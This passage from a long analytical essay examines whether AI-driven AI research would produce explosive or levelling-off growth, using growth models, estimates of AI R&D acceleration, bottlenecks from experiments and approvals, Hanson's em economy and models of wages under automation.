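Here A is a measure of AI's ability, dA/dt is its rate of increase, and k is a constant. If r is 1, doubling A also doubles the rate of progress, and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the rate, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A reaches infinity in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. Felten's equation for chess-like returns behaves much as if r were slightly above 0.

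The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to grow 1,024-fold | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 75 years | Never |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 years | Never |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | Never |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 2 | 50% shorter | 2 years | 2 years |

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to reach infinity. Defenders of the equation claim only that it could fit much of A's rise before something stops the growth.

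The exponent comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.6 times as fast. The exponent β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so growth is slower than exponential when the number of researchers is fixed.

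AI changes this because better AI can mean more researchers. Let C be the available computing power and A the amount of research labour that each unit of it can supply. Then L = CA, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C held constant, this is the original equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is explosive if λ is greater than β, meaning that extra researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it. For example, r is 1.2 if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, and 0.8 if the two values are swapped.

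### More labour or smarter labour

In this derivation, A measures how much research labour AI can supply with a given set of chips, not how intelligent the AI is. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion". If A rises 1,024-fold, the same chips can run 1,024 times as many copies, but each copy may be no smarter than before. Using Karnofsky's figure for what it takes to run a copy, the chips that could run 2.1 million copies for OpenAI at the start of 2026 would run about 2.1 billion after that rise. The equation can therefore blow up while the world remains in a bounded scenario.

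Ord considers the labour explosion a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter. But he thinks economists have not yet modelled an explosion of intelligence itself. Whether a larger workforce could produce smarter AI depends partly on whether many copies can solve problems that a single copy cannot.

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare AI research to picking apples, where AI can reach every apple up to a certain height. Adding pickers of the same height clears the lower branches sooner, but they can't reach the higher apples unless they use some of their time to build a ladder.

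### Why the length of a round matters

Ord's main argument is that AI improves in rounds, while the growth equation treats improvement as continuous. Each round takes time because researchers have to design, train and test a system before it can help build the next one. He compares this to a microphone placed too near a speaker, where the sound gets louder in steps and each step lasts as long as the sound takes to travel back to the microphone.

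If every round takes the same time, AI can complete only finitely many rounds by any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A stays finite however fast the gains grow. A singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the time per round has to shrink towards zero fast enough for the total to be finite. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, meet this condition because they add up to two years, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, shrink too slowly and add up to an infinite time.

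The size of the gains matters little to whether a singularity occurs. They can even get smaller from round to round, provided that their total has no limit. But if the generation time doesn't shrink fast enough, no gains, however large, will produce one.

Ord illustrates the effect with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that AI does all the research needed to double the speed of computers, and that the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until their speed becomes infinite after four years.

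Now suppose that no round can take less than a month, perhaps because a chip factory needs that long to change its process. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. Shortly before the end of the fourth year, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. From then on, their speed doubles every month, which is about 4,000-fold a year. If the best possible chip were a thousand times as fast as the first one, growth would have to level off within months.

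Ord thinks AI in general could follow a similar course. At first, people do the research and ability grows exponentially. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential, which means the growth rate keeps rising. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than at first. Finally, ability levels off as it approaches one of the ceilings he lists.

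A round of AI improvement seems very likely to have a minimum length. In Ord's examples, a round takes decades for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips, months for better pretraining, and seconds for a better scaffold. The shortest rounds would probably soon stop producing gains unless the slower parts improved too.

A minimum generation time limits the speed of growth but not its final level. Growth would level off only for some other reason, such as there being no improvements left to make or the system becoming too complex to improve. Growth can also be dangerously fast without a singularity. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

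Ord's argument also makes forecasts harder to test. If ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after that, someone using the simple equation would conclude that r was above 1 and a singularity was coming. But if the pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which never reaches infinity. Measurements over a limited period can't settle whether a singularity is coming, because growth that looks explosive now may slow later, and growth that looks slow may become explosive. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times.

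### Research that AI can't yet do

AI-led research may also slow down because people still have to do part of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this by dividing AI research into many tasks. In the model, α is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and σ is how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another.

If σ is 0, research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, much as a car needs one engine and four wheels, and spare wheels don't help. As σ rises towards 1, plentiful work on some tasks makes up for more of the shortage elsewhere. With unlimited computing power and L human researchers, the most research capacity possible is

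L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0.5, this comes to L/0.1², or 100 times what the people could do without AI. Everyone moves to the remaining tenth of the tasks, so each of those gets ten times as much human work. If the tasks had to be done in fixed proportions, capacity would rise tenfold. With σ at 0.5, the abundant AI work partly makes up for the scarce human work, which raises capacity another tenfold.

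| Share of tasks AI can do (α) | Limit at σ = 0 | Limit at σ = 0.5 | Limit at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | About 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | About 134,000 times |

These limits assume unlimited AI labour. If AI instead supplied 99 times as much labour as the people, with 90% of tasks automated and σ at 0.5, capacity would rise about 55-fold rather than 100-fold. The choice of σ matters even more. Tadepalli's main estimate is 0.61, but he allows values up to 0.83, which would raise the limit with 90% of tasks automated to about 760,000-fold.

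He calls α "capability" and uses "efficiency" for how much a unit of computing power achieves on the tasks AI can already do. An AI that learns to design an experiment for the first time gains capability. If it later designs the same experiment with half the computation, or designs it better with the same amount, it gains efficiency. In ordinary usage, doing a task better would also count as greater capability.

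Tadepalli separates the quantity of researchers from their quality because the standard equation lets enough weak researchers replace any strong one. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible. He still lets quantity replace quality within a single task, which he finds easier to accept.

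In his model, progress can keep accelerating on fixed chips only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI has to spread the same computing power over more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

The bound matters most before AI becomes moderately superhuman. A system that beats the best experts at almost all intellectual work should be able to do nearly every research task, so α would be close to 1 and the bound would be very high. After that, progress would depend on how much better than people AI could become at each task, and on experiments and chips. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which he considers one of the biggest possible bottlenecks. It also leaves out explosions driven by AI that chooses research directions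 better than any person, which he notes are prominent in the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Tadepalli estimates both kinds of improvement from recent data. For efficiency, he divides the growth rate of AI's efficiency by the growth rate of research staff:

0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Both rates are in natural logarithms per year, so 0.86 means staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio differs from Ord's r, but it must also exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. At 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to sustain progress.

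For capability, he uses METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, and estimates that each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. The resulting ratio is 3.45, well above the threshold. The efficiency and capability ratios are both very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability.

When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, 49% of the draws produced a self-sustaining acceleration. He warns against reading this figure as a probability, because the data are too noisy and come from a period when AI did little of the research. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws, and uncertainty about its growth mattered more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

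Tadepalli's sources give estimates of efficiency gains that differ by more than a factor of ten. The lowest estimate comes from researchers who retrained older models with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but attributed 2,700-fold of it to changes that help more as models get larger. That leaves a gain of about 2.6-fold that doesn't depend on scale. If developers' computing power stayed fixed and they could make only gains that don't depend on scale, his ratio would be about 0.1, and the feedback would have to be roughly ten times stronger to sustain itself.

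Naam reached a similar conclusion in a September 2026 essay, estimating that the feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He cites OpenAI's records of its own research, in which its models, working without help, succeeded only 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks at which they succeeded 80% of the time would take a person about 15 minutes. July's results were no better than the average for the year so far. In METR's earlier tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, the longest tasks with an 80% success rate would take a person about three hours.

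The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, as Naam acknowledges. OpenAI's figures are good evidence that AI couldn't yet run a long research project alone, but weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up research, because an assistant that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still save its user most of a day.

Tom Davidson and his co-authors expect stronger feedback. His work with Daniel Eth, published by Forethought, considers what would happen if AI could run the whole development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing the finished system. According to Tadepalli, Eth and Davidson put the returns to software research between 1 and 4, where a value above 1 means that progress accelerates. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later gave a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, based on progress in computer vision. An estimate based on computer chess is lower,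 at 0.83. Most central estimates are therefore above 1, but not by enough to rule out growth that slows down.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by Cunningham and colleagues that METR introduced in July 2026, also examines whether the feedback could sustain itself. According to Tadepalli, the paper separates capability from efficiency, as he does, but focuses on measuring how strongly progress responds to its inputs. He instead derives that response from a model of tasks, which requires more assumptions but makes better use of historical data.

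### How much faster AI research has become

In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by a large amount, but less than twofold. The private version of the report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company's central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered an overall speed-up of more than twofold plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

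METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has since made the earlier statement look out of date. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and had access to results from unreleased models. They concluded that the company's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
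|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's benchmark index, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, in its report on the model Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| Staff members' estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times |

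Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures for other choices of analysis and for all developers. The figure across all developers is lower, which METR says may be because earlier scores understated the ability of Anthropic's models or because those models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than their rivals.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports that some sceptics still attribute Anthropic's progress to its rapidly growing spending on compute. METR's finding covers only training compute, so greater spending on experiments or on running agents could still have contributed.

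The staff estimates could be consistent with a twofold speed-up for the company. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers these estimates very weak evidence because employees gave them quickly in informal polls. In an earlier trial with software developers, METR (2026) found an effect of 4% among new recruits, too small to distinguish from zero. The true effect could have been much larger, since the trial missed some of the people and tasks that AI helps most. However, METR had also found that developers' reports of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable.

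To avoid relying on self-reports, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) used the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merged. In the second quarter of 2026, they merged eight times as much per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that if each line of code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. That is a strong assumption, because AI may simply write longer programs, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

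Outsiders can't check METR's result properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing the details could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised an analysis by Anthropic. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that public evidence about automated AI research more generally depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and is too thin to support good forecasts.

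Even so, Anthropic has moved closer to METR's view. Shortly before METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

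### From faster research to smarter AI

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that a twofold speed-up in October 2026 is several months ahead of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*. He adds that a naive extrapolation would put fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. Some well-informed forecasters had expected far less. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

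METR also saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to progress in AI research as it has in mathematics, where models went in about three years from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem. He thinks both fields reward persistence and have many easy discoveries left. But a computer can check a proof in hours, whereas AI researchers may have to pay for a large training run and wait months to learn whether an idea works.

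The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful. They find that AI progress has sped up but each unit costs more than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Both findings could be correct, because a company can double its pace for a while by giving its researchers better tools and much more money, even if r is below 1.

We therefore can't tell from the doubling whether the feedback will lead growth to explode or level off, because in Ord's account growth first speeds up in both cases as AI takes over work from people. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that AI still contributes mainly as an assistant, with people in control of the research. A better test would be to hold a developer's staff and computing power fixed and see whether progress kept accelerating. No leading developer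 has tried this, and a commercial one would have little reason to.

Faster progress also doesn't imply a higher ceiling. If AI would level off slightly above the best human experts, doubling the speed of research would get it there in half the time. Anthropic's index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, which are also where developers can most easily train a model beyond human level. A rising score is weaker evidence about work that programs can't check, where Ord worries that AI may level off.

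Naam expects this sort of uneven outcome, with superintelligence in mathematics and parts of programming but not in general judgment. Developers could look for it by having experts blindly grade each new model's work on tasks that require judgment, such as choosing research projects. If those grades levelled off while scores in mathematics and programming kept rising, AI-led research would be carrying AI past a modest level in some fields but not in others.

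## Science and the economy with many moderately superhuman systems

If AI surpassed the best experts in nearly every field and then leveled off, the world would have millions of excellent minds but none with godlike abilities. How far that world would fall short of one where AI kept improving without limit depends on how often a lack of good thinking holds people up.

### A country of geniuses

The best-known description of such a world is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for weeks, and runs at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He also wrote that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" (quoted in TechRadar, *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

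Amodei listed five things that limit what intelligence can do. Some processes in the outside world can't be hurried, so cells don't grow faster because a biologist is smarter. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic or too complex to predict. People also impose limits, for instance by requiring clinical trials or refusing a treatment they distrust. The fifth limit is the laws of physics. He expected intelligence to get around many of these obstacles over time, but never all of them.

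Amodei's main forecast was that AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He argued that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Amodei guessed that hundreds of such discoveries remain to be made and that AI could make them at ten times the present rate or more. He thought this could cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% and double the human lifespan, but he was very sceptical that AI could achieve a century of progress in one year.

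Repeated success is weaker evidence of skill than he suggests, because a scientist who has made one great discovery gets more money and better students for the next. The long delay over CRISPR is better evidence that cleverer people could have moved faster with the knowledge available at the time.

Amodei expected AI to keep getting smarter and to help build its successors, so his forecast doesn't rely on a ceiling. He thought these gains would affect science less than people imagine, because other things would limit progress by then. If he is right, laboratories in the bounded and unbounded scenarios would look much alike for years.

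Amodei's later essays focus more on danger and politics. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) set out to map the risks of powerful AI, which he thought might be one to two years away, as Fortune (2026) reported. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. This slowness is one of his five limits, and a smarter AI wouldn't necessarily reduce it. He told Patel that the underlying technology had advanced about as fast as he expected, give or take a year or two.

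*Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) describes how around 950 AI agents searched a huge DNA database in September 2026 and found a set of enzymes that resembles CRISPR. Anthropic's experts don't know what the enzymes do. The New York Times also reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The agents could search the database at their own speed, but learning what an enzyme does takes laboratory work.

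### When a project has to wait

A project that takes people ten years might consist of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments. If AI thinks ten times as fast, the thinking takes about 11 months and the experiments still take a year, so the whole project takes 1.9 years and is 5.3 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only ten times as fast, because the year of waiting would remain.

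Amdahl's law applies here too. Waiting limits the speedup from faster thinking, just as steps that agents have to do in sequence limit the speedup from adding agents.

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 30% | 2.7 times | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |
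| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

If waiting takes up more than about 9% of the time a person would need for a project, an infinitely fast thinker still takes more than half as long as one that thinks ten times as fast as a person. It finishes only slightly sooner than one that thinks a hundred times as fast, a speed Amodei considered possible for his country of geniuses.

By the same calculation, faster thinking on each project can't by itself produce the century of biology in a decade that Amodei forecasts. Even with thinking a hundred times as fast, a project speeds up tenfold only if waiting takes up no more than 9% of its original time, and a new drug usually spends years in clinical trials. Science would have to run many more projects at once, which is possible because, as Amodei says, many of the big discoveries don't depend on one another. But ten times as many projects need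 something like ten times as many laboratories, and AI copies in a data centre can't supply those alone.

Godlike AI could be much further ahead if it also needed fewer experiments. Suppose that in the ten-year project it thinks instantly and needs only one experiment in ten. It finishes in about five weeks, while the AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person and needs every experiment takes 1.9 years. Godlike AI is then 19 times as fast, instead of less than twice as fast. So people who expect the two worlds to look alike and people who expect them to look utterly different disagree largely about whether a better mind can learn the same things from far fewer experiments.

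### Learning more from each experiment

A yes-or-no test can at best halve the list of possibilities, so finding the right one among *N* equally likely candidates takes at least log₂ *N* tests. Chemists estimate that there are about 10³³ drug-like molecules. If exactly one of them worked, and each test could check any group of molecules at once, even the best choice of tests would take about 110 (log₂ 10³³) to find it.

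Chemists can't test half of all molecules at once, but they already know enough to ignore nearly all of them, and many experiments return far more than a yes or a no. An instrument that measures the activity of 20,000 genes in one run could in principle settle many questions together. The theoretical minimum number of experiments is therefore far below the number that people do. A much better mind might need fewer experiments than people do, though nobody knows how close to the minimum any mind could get.

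Clinical trials show how good ideas can save time and where they stop doing so. For a standard trial that compares a drug with a placebo, statisticians use the approximation

patients per group ≈ 16 / *d*²

where *d* is the drug's average effect, measured in standard deviations of the outcome among patients. A drug with an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation needs about 256 patients per group, and one that works twice as well needs only 64. A brilliant designer could thus finish some trials sooner simply by finding better drugs. But to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that strikes one patient in a thousand, doctors still have to treat about 3,000 people. If the harm appears after five years, they have to wait five years, unless they trust the AI's prediction enough to skip the wait.

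Researchers can also replace a slow experiment with a quick one. In 1903 Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and a more powerful engine than the Wright brothers, but his aeroplane fell into the Potomac. The Wrights had tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, where they could rule out bad ideas quickly and cheaply. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* proposes faster experiments in biology to supply the data for a virtual cell, a computer model on which biologists could try out ideas before going to the laboratory. Biologists could build one without godlike AI, but they would first need a great many measurements. Moderately superhuman systems would therefore also shorten the wait for experimental results, and the 1.9 years in the example is too pessimistic if AI designs the laboratory as well as the project.

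In a bounded world, money can sometimes substitute for insight too. A biologist looking for the one active compound among 1,024 could find it in ten rounds by testing well-chosen mixtures. A robot with 1,024 wells can simply test every compound separately in one round. Testing every candidate works only when the list is short enough, so it will never work on 10³³ molecules.

Researchers could measure how much laboratory work greater intelligence saves. They could take a field whose experiments are on record, hide the results, and let AI models request them one at a time until the models reached a conclusion that scientists later confirmed. The models' training data would have to exclude the answers. If each new generation needed fewer results than the last, greater intelligence would still be saving laboratory time. If the number stopped falling at a level that good human scientists could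 also reach, that would support Amodei's view.

### A simulated search for discoveries

Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, has simulated a simpler version of this problem. His agents look for useful discoveries among 100 real hypotheses, usually mixed with nine false ones for every real one. Many hypotheses become testable only after the agent has confirmed others. At each step, the agent tests the most valuable available hypothesis with probability β, and otherwise tests an available one at random. Each test takes time, whatever the result.

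The regular agent has a β of 0.1, the superintelligent one 0.9, and the perfect chooser 1. Luuk ran these three and two much weaker agents 100 times in each of six settings. A test takes one unit of time in the first four settings and 100 units in the two physical ones. Some settings add approvals, which make ten of the most important tests take 5 or 20 times as long.

| Setting | Regular | Superintelligent | Perfect chooser | Superintelligent over regular | Perfect over superintelligent |
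|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most things known, no false leads | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 times | 1.07 times |
| Most things known, some false leads | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 times | 1.12 times |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 times | 1.12 times |
| Digital, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 times | 1.02 times |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 times | 1.09 times |
| Physical, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 times | 1.07 times |

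At first sight this is strong support for Amodei. Going from regular to superintelligent saves a lot of time, and going on to perfection saves almost none. But much of the result comes from how Luuk set up the scale. If a share *r* of the available hypotheses is worth testing, the chance that an agent picks a good one is

β + (1 − β)*r*

When *r* is close to zero, this is close to β. The superintelligent agent then does about nine times (0.9/0.1) as well as the regular one, and the perfect chooser does 1.11 times (1/0.9) as well as the superintelligent one. β is a probability, so it can't go above 1. If Luuk had called an agent superintelligent at a β of 0.5, the perfect chooser could have been up to twice as fast. We can't tell from the simulation where on this scale a moderately superhuman AI would be.

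The contrast between 902 and 9.4 time units also comes largely from the assumption that a physical test takes a hundred times as long as a digital one. The perfect chooser needed about nine tests in a row in both cases. The regular agent needed about 88 physical tests, so greater intelligence eliminated nearly 80 wasted tests but none of the nine or so that had to succeed.

Godlike AI would have to do better on those nine. It might deduce some of the answers from theory, learn several from a single experiment, or build an instrument that makes each test quicker. Luuk's simulated agents can't do any of this. He replies that a new instrument or method must pass slow tests before anyone can rely on it, but he accepts that it could then make later experiments much faster, and that his simulation leaves this out. His agents also test one hypothesis at a time. With enough laboratories, the regular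 agent could have tested every available hypothesis at once, and choosing hypotheses well would have saved more money than time.

The approvals matter more for comparing the two worlds. In the digital setting, they made the superintelligent agent almost five times slower but the regular one only 1.6 times slower, because the superintelligent agent wastes little time on bad ideas and so spends most of its time waiting for permission. If regulators required the same trials from everyone, and a godlike system obeyed them, it would gain much less from its ability.

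### The other 96 per cent

In The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, gives Los Alamos as a historical example of a country of geniuses. Robert Oppenheimer, Niels Bohr, Richard Feynman and others designed the atomic bomb there. The historian Alex Wellerstein has calculated that Los Alamos accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion. The plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. Oppenheimer told Congress that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but also that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

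But better thinking could have saved more than the 4%. The project paid for three different methods of enriching uranium because nobody knew which would work best. It also tried gas centrifuges and gave up on them. Engineers later developed centrifuges that use only a few per cent of the electricity needed for gaseous diffusion, one of the wartime methods. A cleverer team might have shrunk the plants, but centrifuges needed years of further work on materials and bearings, and someone would still have had to build thousands of them.

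An AI could also improve a factory by relying more on persistence and a large memory than on exceptional intelligence. Noah Smith, in an essay that Asia Times republished in July 2026, gives the example of Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for the most advanced chipmaking machines. If one of those mirrors were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. No one at Zeiss could write down how the company makes them so smooth, because the skill is spread across its staff in thousands of small tricks. Smith suggests that an AI fed data from sensors and smart glasses could pick up such tricks, propose small changes, and learn from the results much faster than a company does now.

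He also speculates that some parts of nature follow what he calls cloud laws, regularities too complicated for a person to grasp or write down but usable by a machine that can hold enormous amounts of data at once. Language seems to be an example, since models became fluent before linguists could write down how it works. If turbulence or the economy also follows cloud laws, an AI only modestly smarter than people but very patient could open up fields of science that people can't work in.

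### Hanson's economy of copies

The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is still the most detailed picture of an economy that runs on copied minds. Its workers are ems, which are computer emulations of particular human brains. They are no cleverer than the people they were copied from, so the book describes a world at the bottom of the bounded range, or slightly below it.

Hanson reasons that employers would copy only the best workers, so most ems would descend from a few hundred people. Whenever an em's wage rose above the cost of running it, someone would make another copy, so wages would fall until they barely covered hardware, energy and cooling. A typical em would think about a thousand times as fast as a person, and many would exist for only a few hours to do one task. Hanson expects the economy to double every month or so, and the era might last only one or two calendar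 years. Ordinary people would retire and live on income from land or shares, or on charity.

The growth rate is the weakest part. Hanson draws partly on history, where the time the world economy took to double fell from roughly a thousand years among farmers to about 15 in the industrial age, and he supposes that another jump of that size may follow. Two or three past jumps are a thin basis for a forecast. In an economy where machines do everything, growth depends on how quickly machines can produce more machines:

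growth rate = share of output reinvested × (yearly output / value of the machines) − wear

Rich countries today produce output each year worth about a third of their capital. A fully automated economy with the same ratio, reinvesting half of its output and losing 5% of its capital a year to wear, would grow by about 12% a year and double in a little over six years, which is extremely fast by current standards. Doubling every month would require machines that produce more than eight times their own value every year, about 25 times the present ratio, even if all output were reinvested.

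The equation has no term for the machines' intelligence. Smarter machines could raise the ratio by designing better factories, but if robots could do the physical work, an economy of moderately superhuman systems could already grow several times as fast as any rich country does.

### Scarce tasks

Until machines can do everything, the remaining human work may hold back growth. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explained how in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). When AI makes some tasks cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on the tasks it can't do. If accounting cost nothing but nursing still required nurses, a hospital would spend almost its whole budget on nursing, and better accounting software would hardly reduce its costs.

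Suppose that AI multiplies the amount of work done on half of the economy's tasks, measured by their cost, while everything else stays fixed. As in Tadepalli's model of AI research, σ is how easily plentiful work on some tasks makes up for a shortage elsewhere. Multiplying half of the work by *m* multiplies total output by

(0.5*m*^ρ + 0.5)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

| σ | Output with 10 times as much AI work | With 1,000 times as much | With unlimited AI work |
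|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 times | 1.19 times | 1.19 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 8.3 times | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 2.9 times | 17 times | 512 times |

When σ is 0.5, the formula is exactly the bottleneck sum for a project that spends half of its time waiting. At or below that value, there is little difference between having one godlike system and having many modest ones. When σ is close to 1, the difference is very large, though running more copies of a modest system makes up part of it. Economists usually find that broad kinds of work are hard to substitute for one another over a few years, but firms have more ways to rearrange production over decades, so the lower rows may become more relevant with time.

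The table also holds half of the economy fixed. If AI takes over the tasks in that half too, the limit disappears and growth depends on how fast machines can make more machines. A moderately superhuman system could design and control the robots needed for this.

### What happens to wages

Partial automation can raise wages, because the people who do the remaining tasks are in short supply. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), model what happens as AI automates increasingly complex tasks. If there are always enough tasks that AI can't do, wages can rise indefinitely. If AI eventually learns them all, wages at first rise with output and then collapse, possibly before automation is complete, once there are too many people for the remaining jobs.

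People would still have work as long as chips were scarce. Say an hour on a chip can produce $200 of drug design or $20 of bookkeeping. The owner will use it for drug design, and a human bookkeeper can still earn $20 an hour even though the AI is better at bookkeeping. But if companies build so many chips that another hour of drug design brings in only $15, they will start using chips for bookkeeping, and the bookkeeper will have to accept lower pay.

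Pascual Restrepo reaches a similar result in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). In his model, wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could do the same job. Total pay doesn't have to fall below its pre-AI level, but its share of national income shrinks towards zero as computing power grows. Denain and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 already cost a small fraction of a software engineer's pay on the tasks it could do. If copies at that price were plentiful and could do the whole job, engineers would face job losses or much lower pay.

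None of these models requires AI to be much better than people. An AI that does a job as well as a person for less money pushes the wage down, just as a far more capable AI would. A limit on how smart AI becomes would therefore do little to protect jobs, except those that need abilities above the limit. Some people would also keep jobs because customers prefer a person, as spectators prefer human sprinters to faster machines.

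### Who owns the copies

In Hanson's book, many ems keep what they earn, however little that is. By contrast, everything customers pay for a trained model's work goes to the people who own the weights, chips, power plants and land.

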